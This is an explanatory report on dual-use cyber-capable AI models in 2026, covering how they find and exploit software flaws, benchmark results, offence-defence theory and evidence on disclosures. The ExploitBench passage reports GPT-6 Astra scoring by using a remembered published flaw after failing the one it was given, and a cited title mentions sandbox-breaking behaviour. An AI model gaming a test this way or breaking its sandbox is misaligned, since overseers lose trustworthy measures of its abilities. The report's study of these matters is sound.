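# Dual-use tensions in cyber-capable AI: attack and defence, disclosure and secrecy, competition and cooperation

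## What can cyber-capable AI do, and why does the same skill serve attack and defence?

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or carry out a multi-step break-in with little human help. The same model can also draft letters and write ordinary programs. These abilities in cyber security are recent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked them since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

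On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. Mosk (2026) recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the model. In September OpenAI, a rival developer, released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level of its own scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

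### The life of a flaw

About seventeen years ago, developers added a routine to FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers, that copied data from the network into a space too small to hold it. This was a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. It let a stranger anywhere on the internet take complete control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. If anyone noticed, they did not say so publicly. That made the flaw a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the vendor does not know about it or has not yet repaired it.

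Mythos Preview found the flaw in early 2026. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model spent several hours on hundreds of files from the core of FreeBSD and then returned a working exploit, with no human involvement after the initial request. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that makes use of a vulnerability.

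Once a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. The report then goes to the vendor or, for an open-source project, to the maintainer, the person or team, often unpaid, that looks after the code and fixes its flaws. Most finders follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the vendor privately and publish only after a fix or an agreed deadline, often 90 days. The flaw also receives a CVE, an entry with a standard identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Mosk explains that an authorised issuer (Microsoft and Google are issuers for their own products) reserves the identifier once it accepts the report, and usually publishes the entry together with the fix. The FreeBSD flaw is listed as CVE-2026-4747.

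A published fix protects a machine only after the owner installs it. Until then, the machine has an N-day, a flaw that is publicly known and usually fixable but not yet fixed there. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days.

Many flaws stall before that point. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, estimates that the company had by then reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Most of the reports were also recent. But several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

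### How a model searches code

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed container with no internet connection, and essentially asked the model, in a paragraph of instructions, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code and guesses where it might fail. Then it runs the program to test the guess, adds debugging code if the result is unclear, and revises the guess or drops it. It finishes by either stating that it found nothing or writing a report with steps to reproduce the fault and an input or piece of code that demonstrates it.

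To cover a large project, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that takes in raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy read each report and discarded flaws too obscure to matter. On OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, about a thousand such runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $50 understates the cost of finding such a flaw.

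Much of a model's success at finding flaws depends on the testing step, which works better for some flaws than for others. A program that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it tends to crash or set off an automatic checker, so, as Mosk points out, a model can propose a flaw of this type and verify it with almost no effort. Anthropic once sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were genuine. A login page that admits the wrong person does not crash, so to catch that fault the model has to work out what the programmer intended, and no checker can confirm the answer afterwards. Carlini and colleagues maintain that Mythos Preview does this reliably, but when they made that claim, most of the flaws behind it were still unrepaired and therefore unpublished.

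Outside reviewers have confirmed most of the reports they checked. According to Anthropic, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They accepted 1,587 (91%) as real, but agreed that the flaw was high or critical in only 1,094 (62% of those assessed).

Keeping source code private offers less protection than it might seem to. Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program, search it for flaws, and check its guesses against the original. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this skill on 262 compiled files, built in different ways from 19 privately written programs. GPT-6 Astra met every objective for 99.2% of the files within four tries, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

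### Why attack and defence share the skill

Attackers and defenders can use the same procedure. Both need to know whether a flaw is real and how serious it is, and a working exploit shows them. The FreeBSD exploit exists because the researchers asked for exploits so they could rank the flaws by severity. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have assumed from the source code alone that a standard protection made this flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the protection did not apply at that spot. A defender who refused to write exploits might therefore have ranked one of the system's worst flaws too low.

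Crashing a program proves that it has a flaw, but taking control of the machine usually requires getting past several more protections, often by combining flaws. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of Linux that an outsider could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine become its administrator. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was good at finding flaws but almost never succeeded in exploiting them, so for a short time there was a model whose skill leaned towards defence.

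The next model, Mythos Preview, no longer had that lean. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train it for exploitation, and that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairs. This is the best reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that a developer cannot keep the defensive skills and leave out the rest. With the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately limited gains in certain AI-research skills during training and reported no loss in related coding ability, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Whether something similar could work for exploit-writing is an open question, and a harder one, because defenders also want exploits.

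A published fix protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers target those who have not yet done so. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the mistake was; Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. In the two cases the researchers describe in detail, it started with only the CVE identifier and a pointer to the code change. One of the two took under a day and cost under $2,000; a skilled person has traditionally needed days or weeks. For some of the flaws, the model consulted walkthroughs that others had already published, so its success rate on new fixes might be lower.

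Some tasks do favour one side. Writing a repair, sorting duplicate reports, installing updates and moving old systems to safer ones are of little use to an attacker. AISI spent two weeks having models look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and fixed several, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. Hiding inside a network is the clearest example of a skill that favours attackers, since the network's owner has no need to hide, except through hired testers who want to know whether the alarms work. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber skills, measures this skill separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion tasks and Astra 52%, while success in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. The evasion tasks are only part of a 22-task suite, so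 this is weak evidence that skill at evasion does not automatically rise with the skills that attackers and defenders share.

### What the tests measure

AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The newer version also completed a second network, with simulated industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of a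 real gain, because no model had completed that network before.

These networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Each attack also starts with the model already inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones. In July the networks still lacked active defenders. Because scores on evasion were flat, tests without defenders probably overstate the models' ability. AISI's cap on the computation for each run has the opposite effect, because performance was still improving at the cap.

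Exploit-writing has been tested more, and the jump in ability is easier to see. Carlini and colleagues took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, and had models try to write exploits for them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits would by itself have taken over a user's machine.

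ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and graders check for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to making the program execute anything the attacker likes. In OpenAI's version of the scoring, the model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts reaches that last stage, and otherwise k/16, where k is the number of different capabilities it showed. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws, so a model that showed eight capabilities on every flaw and never took full control would score 50%. Mosk cites a US government evaluation in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1.

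Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI distrusts the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set. Some of the drop may be due to scoring rather than memory, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution, without the partial credit. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

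An academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, is harder. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%), according to Mosk. ExploitGym, which appears to be a revised version, has 869 tasks. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, and partial progress earns no credit. Astra scored 42.4% on this version, according to noze.

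Finding flaws is harder to score than exploiting them, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported that models had already become too capable for every benchmark that tests finding flaws in source code. Anthropic has since measured how many of 1,829 published flaws a model can find again. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. This is the developer's own test, the models may have seen the flaws in training, and the rediscovery rate does not show how many false alarms the models also raised.

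The most telling results on Astra involve zero-days, which it could not have memorised. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system while experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours, adapted the attack to the official release in another 12, and needed less than 12 hours for the operating system. In Irregular's tests on real software and devices with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular recorded no success against a fully hardened target. This need not contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work together for many hours, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Together, the findings leave some doubt about whether Astra meets the "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical, since OpenAI's published expert tests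 cover two targets.

Because the same skill serves attack and defence, the people who build, use and regulate these models cannot simply choose a defensive version. They can choose who gets the strongest models, a choice that depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. They can also choose when to disclose or withhold information about flaws, capabilities and incidents. Rival developers and states have to decide whether to race or cooperate, and each would suffer only part of the harm done by the others' models.

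## Does faster bug-finding favour attackers or defenders in theory?

Software vendors and criminals can both use a model that makes the search for flaws ten times faster. Who gains more depends on who finds each flaw first and how long the fix takes to reach affected machines. Security writers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. It is more useful to ask whether and how AI will shift the balance.

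### One way in

People often claim that attackers must have the advantage because they need only one way in, while a defender has to guard everything. Simple arithmetic gives this claim some support. Suppose a system has ten flaws and defenders have a 65% chance of closing each one in time, independently of the others. The chance that they close all ten is 0.65^10, or about 1%. If they improve to 93% per flaw, the chance is still only 48%, and they would need about 99% per flaw to have a 90% chance of closing all ten.

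But this assumes that one flaw is enough. Many attacks need several flaws in a row, which lowers the attacker's odds. If an intruder has to get through three layers, each with a single flaw that defenders leave open 35% of the time, all three are open only 4% of the time. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) mentions Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which used four separate zero-days in Windows.

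*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts a broader objection from the scholar Rebecca Slayton. In her view, the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs to build and run a capable organisation, and those costs differ between actors. A bank with a hundred security engineers and a town council with none would then face quite different balances, even if both ran the same software.

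Defenders also own the code, so they can find and fix flaws before release, when attackers have had no chance to use them. Google's AI, for example, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, early enough for the developers to fix it before the faulty version came out. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call this control over the code a crucial advantage and expect AI review to reduce the number of flaws per line in the long run. They expect only a small benefit at first, because most code in use is old, and in August 2025 models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. AI also lets people write more software, and Murphy and Stone take no position on whether the extra code will add more flaws than better review removes. Open-source projects face a further difficulty because they develop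 in public, where attackers can search new code as soon as the maintainers can.

### Are flaws scarce or plentiful?

Finding and fixing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. In a program with few flaws, each repair removes a significant share of what attackers could use, but in one with thousands, attackers will probably find different flaws and the repair achieves little.

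In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this into a calculation. Imagine a well-meaning researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the fix, and they break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no cost unless somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumed that this second finder is always malicious, which favours reporting. The attacker then uses the flaw in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase follows anyway. With p as the chance of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

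p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

This condition is hard to meet. If the public phase costs $10 million and the secret phase $2 million, p has to be above 83%, and even if the two phases cost the same, it has to be above 50%. But p can't exceed the share of the program's flaws that people find during its lifetime. If they find 50 out of 1,000, p is at most 5%.

If repairs were substantially reducing the number of flaws left to find, people should find fewer in a given version of a program as it ages. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for years. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* reports that the data on four operating systems showed no significant decline, and that the most favourable reading of 1,391 flaws gave a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla concluded that reporting flaws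 was, on balance, bad for the public.

Ozment replied in 2005 with better data. The database that Rescorla had used could misdate a discovery by several months, so Ozment worked out the ages of the flaws in one version of OpenBSD himself. Two statistical models fitted the data, and both implied a shrinking pool of flaws. He and Stuart Schechter later used a larger data set and still found a decline, though it started later and was slower. Ozment also found that independent researchers often came across the same flaw within a short time, contrary to Rescorla's assumption that discovery is mostly random. When a mailing list reader had objected in 2004 that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla had answered that the question was open and needed more study.

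Ozment had warned that a new search technique can set off a burst of discoveries, and the flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 are consistent with that. They suggest that how scarce flaws are depends on the searcher. Even if software contains too many flaws to find them all, those that a particular model can find may be few enough to exhaust. Whoever first ran that model thoroughly would then have a real advantage until a stronger one arrived.

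AI also changes both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If many people search the same code with similar models, p rises, which strengthens the case for reporting. But the case weakens if models help attackers turn published fixes into exploits, because that raises C_pub.

### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. Take a program with N flaws. Attackers put in effort A and defenders put in effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days that attackers can expect to end up with is

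min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

which is the number of flaws they find multiplied by the share that defenders missed. With ten flaws and one unit of effort each, attackers expect 0.9 zero-days. With five units each they expect 2.5, with eight 1.6, and with ten none. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Eventually defenders have found nearly everything and attackers have nothing left to themselves. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country that builds a wall along its border. Finishing the wall more than doubles the value of the first half, because invaders can simply go round a half-built one.

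Faster bug-finding helps defenders only if they can find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever launch enough interceptors to stop every incoming missile, so they expect that more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker. The same would be true of software if flaws were very plentiful. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, raising each side's effort from 50 units to 100 increases the attackers' expected zero-days from 47.5 to 90. Rescorla described this situation, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that their model agrees with him when effort is low enough. New code also keeps adding flaws, which the simple version of their model leaves out. They say defence wins decisively in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

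Their formula also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. With automated tools, the two sides might find the same flaws more often than they do with human searchers. This overlap would help defenders, since a flaw known to both sides is not a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore regard the short-term effect of automation as ambiguous, because more searching helps attackers at first but more overlap may offset that advantage.

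The model leaves out two delays. First, it treats users as protected as soon as defenders know about a flaw, although the repair may take months to reach them. Second, it has only one round, so a flaw that attackers find in January and defenders find in June counts as harmless, even though attackers had five months to use it.

### A race with a repair delay

A small model can put time back in. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Defenders find a given flaw at rate d per year and attackers find it at rate a. Once defenders find it, the repair takes T years to reach users. Defenders find the flaw first with probability d/(a+d). Attackers must then fail to find it during the delay, which happens with probability e^(−aT). Over a long horizon, the chance that the flaw is closed before attackers have it is therefore

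S = d/(a+d) × e^(−aT).

In the starting case, a = 0.1, d = 0.2 and T = 0.25, so on average attackers would need ten years to find the flaw and defenders five, and a repair takes three months.

| Change from the starting point | a | d | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 52% |
| Both sides search ten times faster, and repairs are ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 0.025 | 65% |
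| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 2 | 0.25 | 93% |
| Only attackers search ten times faster | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Both sides search a hundred times faster | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 5% |

If both sides search ten times faster, defenders still find the flaw first two-thirds of the time, but attackers are more likely to find it during the three-month wait for the repair. Making repairs ten times faster cancels this effect exactly. Repair speed therefore matters more as search gets faster. Before search sped up, the same improvement in repairs would have raised S by only about one and a half percentage points, because an attacker who needs ten years to find a flaw is unlikely to find it in three months.

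Even instant repairs could not raise S above 67%, because attackers find the other third of the flaws first. Defenders can exceed that limit only by searching faster relative to attackers or by searching before release. This is the theoretical case for giving defenders a head start with a new model, though the 93% in the table lasts only as long as attackers lack a comparable model.

The same rates show how much Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on what they chose to count. For a single flaw, the chance that attackers know about it and defenders do not at the end of one year is 8% at the starting rates, 14% if both sides search five times faster, 9% at ten times and 2% at twenty times. This is the rise and fall they describe. But the chance that attackers find the flaw first at some point during the year rises from 9% to 32% at ten times the speed and 33% at twenty, and never comes down.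 The average time they have the flaw to themselves shrinks from five years to six months at ten times the speed and three months at twenty. That is a large loss for a spy who wants to keep using the flaw for years, but a very small one for a thief who needs only an afternoon.

The delay T has two parts that differ a good deal: a private part, T1, before the vendor publishes the fix, and a public part, T2, after it. Let b be the faster rate at which attackers get hold of the flaw once they can study the fix. Then

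S = d/(a+d) × e^(−a×T1 − b×T2).

Suppose the starting three months consist of two private months and one month in which the fix is public but a machine's owner hasn't installed it. If attackers need three months on average to work out an exploit from the fix (b = 4), S falls from 65% to 47%. If they need a week (b = 52), it falls below 1%. The last month can therefore matter more than the first two, though how fast attackers actually work has to be measured. S also depends on the owner, since customers can install the same fix months apart.

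The model assumes constant search rates, but some flaws are easier for everyone to find. The flaws that defenders find are therefore likely to be ones that attackers would find quickly too, so S somewhat understates the effect of the delay. The model also treats all attackers as one, so a flaw counts as lost once any of them has it, whether or not they use it. It leaves out firewalls, alarms and other defences that might stop an intruder who has a working exploit. Both simplifications make S too pessimistic a measure of actual harm. The model also assumes that fixes always work and never introduce new flaws. Finally, S is a share, so it does not change if the number of flaws grows. Out of 100 flaws a year, 35 escape defenders at the starting rates and 7 when only defenders speed up. If AI-written software tripled the number of new flaws, the 7 would become 21.

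### When repairs have to queue

The wait for a repair gets longer when reports pile up, but in the race T is fixed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical paper from October, replaces the fixed delay with a queue. New flaws appear at a steady rate, defenders discover each one after a random delay, and a repair team works through the discovered flaws in order. Meanwhile, attackers gather around each open flaw. Some arrive independently, each one attracts others, and each leaves after exploiting the flaw. The aim is to find how many times, on average, attackers exploit a flaw before defenders repair it.

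This average is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover a flaw and the repair team's spare capacity, which is the rate at which it can repair flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear. In the paper's example, the team can repair 1.0 flaws per unit of time and 0.8 new ones appear, so its spare capacity is 0.2. Defenders discover a flaw at rate 0.25. Attackers attract others at rate 0.4 and leave at rate 0.25, so their number grows at rate 0.15, which is below both limits. At these rates, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average.

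Cosandal and colleagues then double what AI does for each side. Defenders' discovery rate rises to 0.5 and their repair capacity to 2.0, which leaves 1.2 after new flaws. Attackers now attract others at 0.8 but still leave at 0.25, so their number grows at 0.55. Because that is faster than defenders discover flaws, a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long, and gather so many attackers, that the average becomes infinite, even though not every flaw attracts endless attacks. The chance that defenders discover a flaw before attackers do stays at 38%, because it follows the same d/(a+d) rule as in the simple race, so all the extra harm comes from what happens while the flaw is open.

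Making both sides twice as good can improve security, leave it unchanged or make it far worse, depending on which rates AI changes. Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave, and the rate at which new flaws appear, to isolate the effect of AI on everything else. But an attacker with a better model might well finish sooner too. If attackers also exploit flaws and leave twice as fast, the same formula gives an average of about 7, compared with the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, the average returns to 34, because everything now happens at double speed. The infinite average also requires attackers to keep multiplying without limit. It does not occur in a second version of the model, where their interest in a flaw fades with time.

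Another result is more robust. For a fixed total of discovery and repair capacity, defenders do best when they discover flaws at a rate equal to the repair team's spare capacity, meaning the rate at which it can fix flaws minus the rate at which they arrive. This holds for any pattern of attackers that does not depend on how long the flaw stays open, but it assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of repair. An organisation that buys a powerful bug-finder and hires nobody to handle the reports will move away from that balance.

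The queue example also applies only when conditions are steady. A new model that searches decades of old code produces a surge of reports, like the hundreds Anthropic sent to open-source maintainers. If the example's unit of time is a day, a team that can fix only 0.2 more flaws a day than arrive needs 50 days to clear ten extra reports, and every later report waits behind them.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

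Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in repairs as a single defender. Murphy and Stone think this hides the organisations most at risk, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These are companies and public bodies with old software, few security staff and slow updates. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

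Many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and choose targets that pay. Suppose an intrusion takes $10,000 of skilled labour and has a one-in-five chance of earning $20,000. The expected return is $4,000, which is less than the cost, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If a model cuts the cost to $500, the same organisation becomes a profitable target although its security has not changed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to have this effect by taking over much of the labour and by allowing less skilled people to attack. They also expect it to remove some of the habits and reused tools that help investigators identify attackers, which would weaken the threat of arrest.

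AI can also improve these organisations' defences by helping vendors write fixes, keeping a list of every machine and program on a network, and spotting suspicious traffic. But Murphy and Stone point out that many break-ins happen long after a fix is available, so most organisations are not held back by how fast vendors write fixes. Tools for the other two tasks have to be adapted to each organisation's network, which takes money and staff.

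Their main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in some software it used and began installing the fix almost at once, but it missed an application on an old part of its network. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million people. The company took 76 days to notice. An AI tool that tracked every machine might have found the forgotten application. But an audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax keep an accurate inventory and automate its updates, and it had not finished either. It might not have managed to install the AI tool either.

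Some organisations are also slow because their suppliers are slow. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in a common encryption library, website operators could update quickly, but owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own product. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their products were never fixed.

One objection is that attackers have deliberately spared most organisations to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people become able to attack, and that attackers often cannot predict the damage they will do. Weak organisations could also hand their systems over to large providers that install updates for them. Murphy and Stone accept that this can be better than running neglected systems in-house, but moving old systems is itself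 slow. Their argument is a forecast based mostly on surveys and on cases that predate these models, and they acknowledge that Equifax alone does not prove a trend.

Under the race formula, security can improve on average while the weakest organisations become much less safe. Suppose 90% of machines belong to owners who install a fix within a day and 10% to owners who take a month. With the same two private months and starting rates as before, and with attackers needing three months to exploit a published fix, S is 65% for the prompt owners and 47% for the slow ones, an average of 63%. If defenders then search ten times faster and attackers can exploit a published fix in a week, S rises to 81% for the prompt owners and falls to about 1% for the slow ones, while the average rises to 73%.

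Faster search helps both groups because defenders find more flaws first. But every flaw they find leads to a published fix, and the slow owners are then exposed for a month. The average can also fall, dropping to 44% if attackers search ten times faster too.

Averages over machines also don't account for attackers choosing their targets. Attackers can scan most of the internet in minutes, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it easier to tell from such scans which machines still run a faulty version. If so, attacks will concentrate on the slow 10%. Much of the resulting harm falls on people outside the organisations attacked, as in 2017, when the WannaCry malware disrupted Britain's National Health Service about two months after Microsoft released the fix.

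## Who gained in 2026, attackers or defenders?

In the simple race between attackers and defenders, defenders gain most when only they can search for flaws faster. Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026. Twelve large American organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and many were using it by March. IBM joined in May. Attackers did not have the model. Mosk used this period to measure how many flaws the 13 firms disclosed, how long vendors took to fix flaws, and how many flaws attackers exploited.

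### More flaws found

Disclosures were rising elsewhere too, so counting flaws at the 13 firms before and after the launch would mislead. Mosk instead used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at these firms with the change at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models throughout. Mosk assumes that, without access, disclosures at the 13 firms would have grown as they did at the barred firms, and attributes any growth beyond that to access.

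The 13 firms disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month each in the six months before the launch and 116 afterwards, about four times as many. The Chinese firms together went from 157 a month to 193, or 1.2 times as many. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that access more than tripled disclosures. But Microsoft and Google dominate those totals, so Mosk weights every firm equally in the main estimate, which puts disclosures at about 2.2 times what they would otherwise have been.

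The increase included high-impact flaws, those with an above-average damage score, which rose by about 150%. Flaws that no crash or automatic check can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a machine can verify. This supports Carlini and colleagues' claim that the model can work out what a programmer intended. Disclosures of flaws that had waited more than three months for publication did not increase, so a backlog of old reports does not explain the rise.

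The most direct evidence that the model itself was responsible is who was credited with finding each flaw. Finds credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. However, reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also tripled, from 18 to 54. The firms' own finds make up only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths if uncredited flaws are counted as the firms' own. Publicly available AI tools may explain some of the rest. The comparison with Chinese firms removes the effect of those tools only if outsiders used them just as much on Chinese products.

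The result holds up in most of Mosk's checks. He finds no effect when he pretends the launch happened in April 2025, and the two groups did not clearly diverge in the months before access. The increase is between 100% and 140% when he leaves out any one of the 13 firms, and about 90% when he uses only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name.

Two checks give smaller figures. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, the increase is only about 40%, and it is statistically significant on just one of his two tests. This comparison covers only two months of access, ending in May, because on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 further organisations without naming them, and some of the 26 may have been among them. Oracle, for example, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 a month from June to September. The other check allows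 for Claude Opus 4.6, which the 13 firms could use from February and the Chinese firms could not. This reduces the increase due to Mythos Preview to about 63%. That may be too low, since many of the firms were already using Mythos Preview in March and the calculation can attribute some of the flaws it found to the older model.

Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, have their own AI models, and must by law report flaws to a ministry within two days. If Beijing had told them to publish less after April 2026, the effect of access to Mythos Preview would look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published more flaws themselves after the launch, and the share published through independent issuers, which do not need the vendor's consent, stayed at just over 60%. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws from ever reaching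 a public database.

Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, which produce some of the world's most widely used software. The estimate shows what such firms gained over competitors with weaker AI, but not what a small company, or one of Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations, would gain from the same model.

### No slowdown in repairs

The extra discoveries could have delayed repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026 by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that tells vendors about flaws found by outsiders. The 13 firms did not become slower at fixing these flaws relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Makers of Linux distributions, who package fixes for users, still took a median of one day to ship them.

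Both measures leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed or disclosed. Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. A backlog could have been growing without appearing in his data.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

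These figures don't by themselves show that defenders gained, because the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can also fall when firms disclose more flaws. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, which is 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6%. That drop of 0.8 percentage points is nearly as large as the one in the study, even though attackers exploit the same number of flaws.

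This seems to be what happened, since the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive rather than established. Dilution also partly explains the fall in the share of zero-days. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack, whereas models that read code usually find flaws that no attack has revealed. Adding many such flaws lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

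The number of exploited flaws did not rise, which is the more informative result. At the old rate, attackers would have exploited about 17 of the 1,200 extra flaws in the example. Rescorla worried that publishing a flaw hands it to attackers, but Mosk finds no evidence of that for the extra flaws in their first three months.

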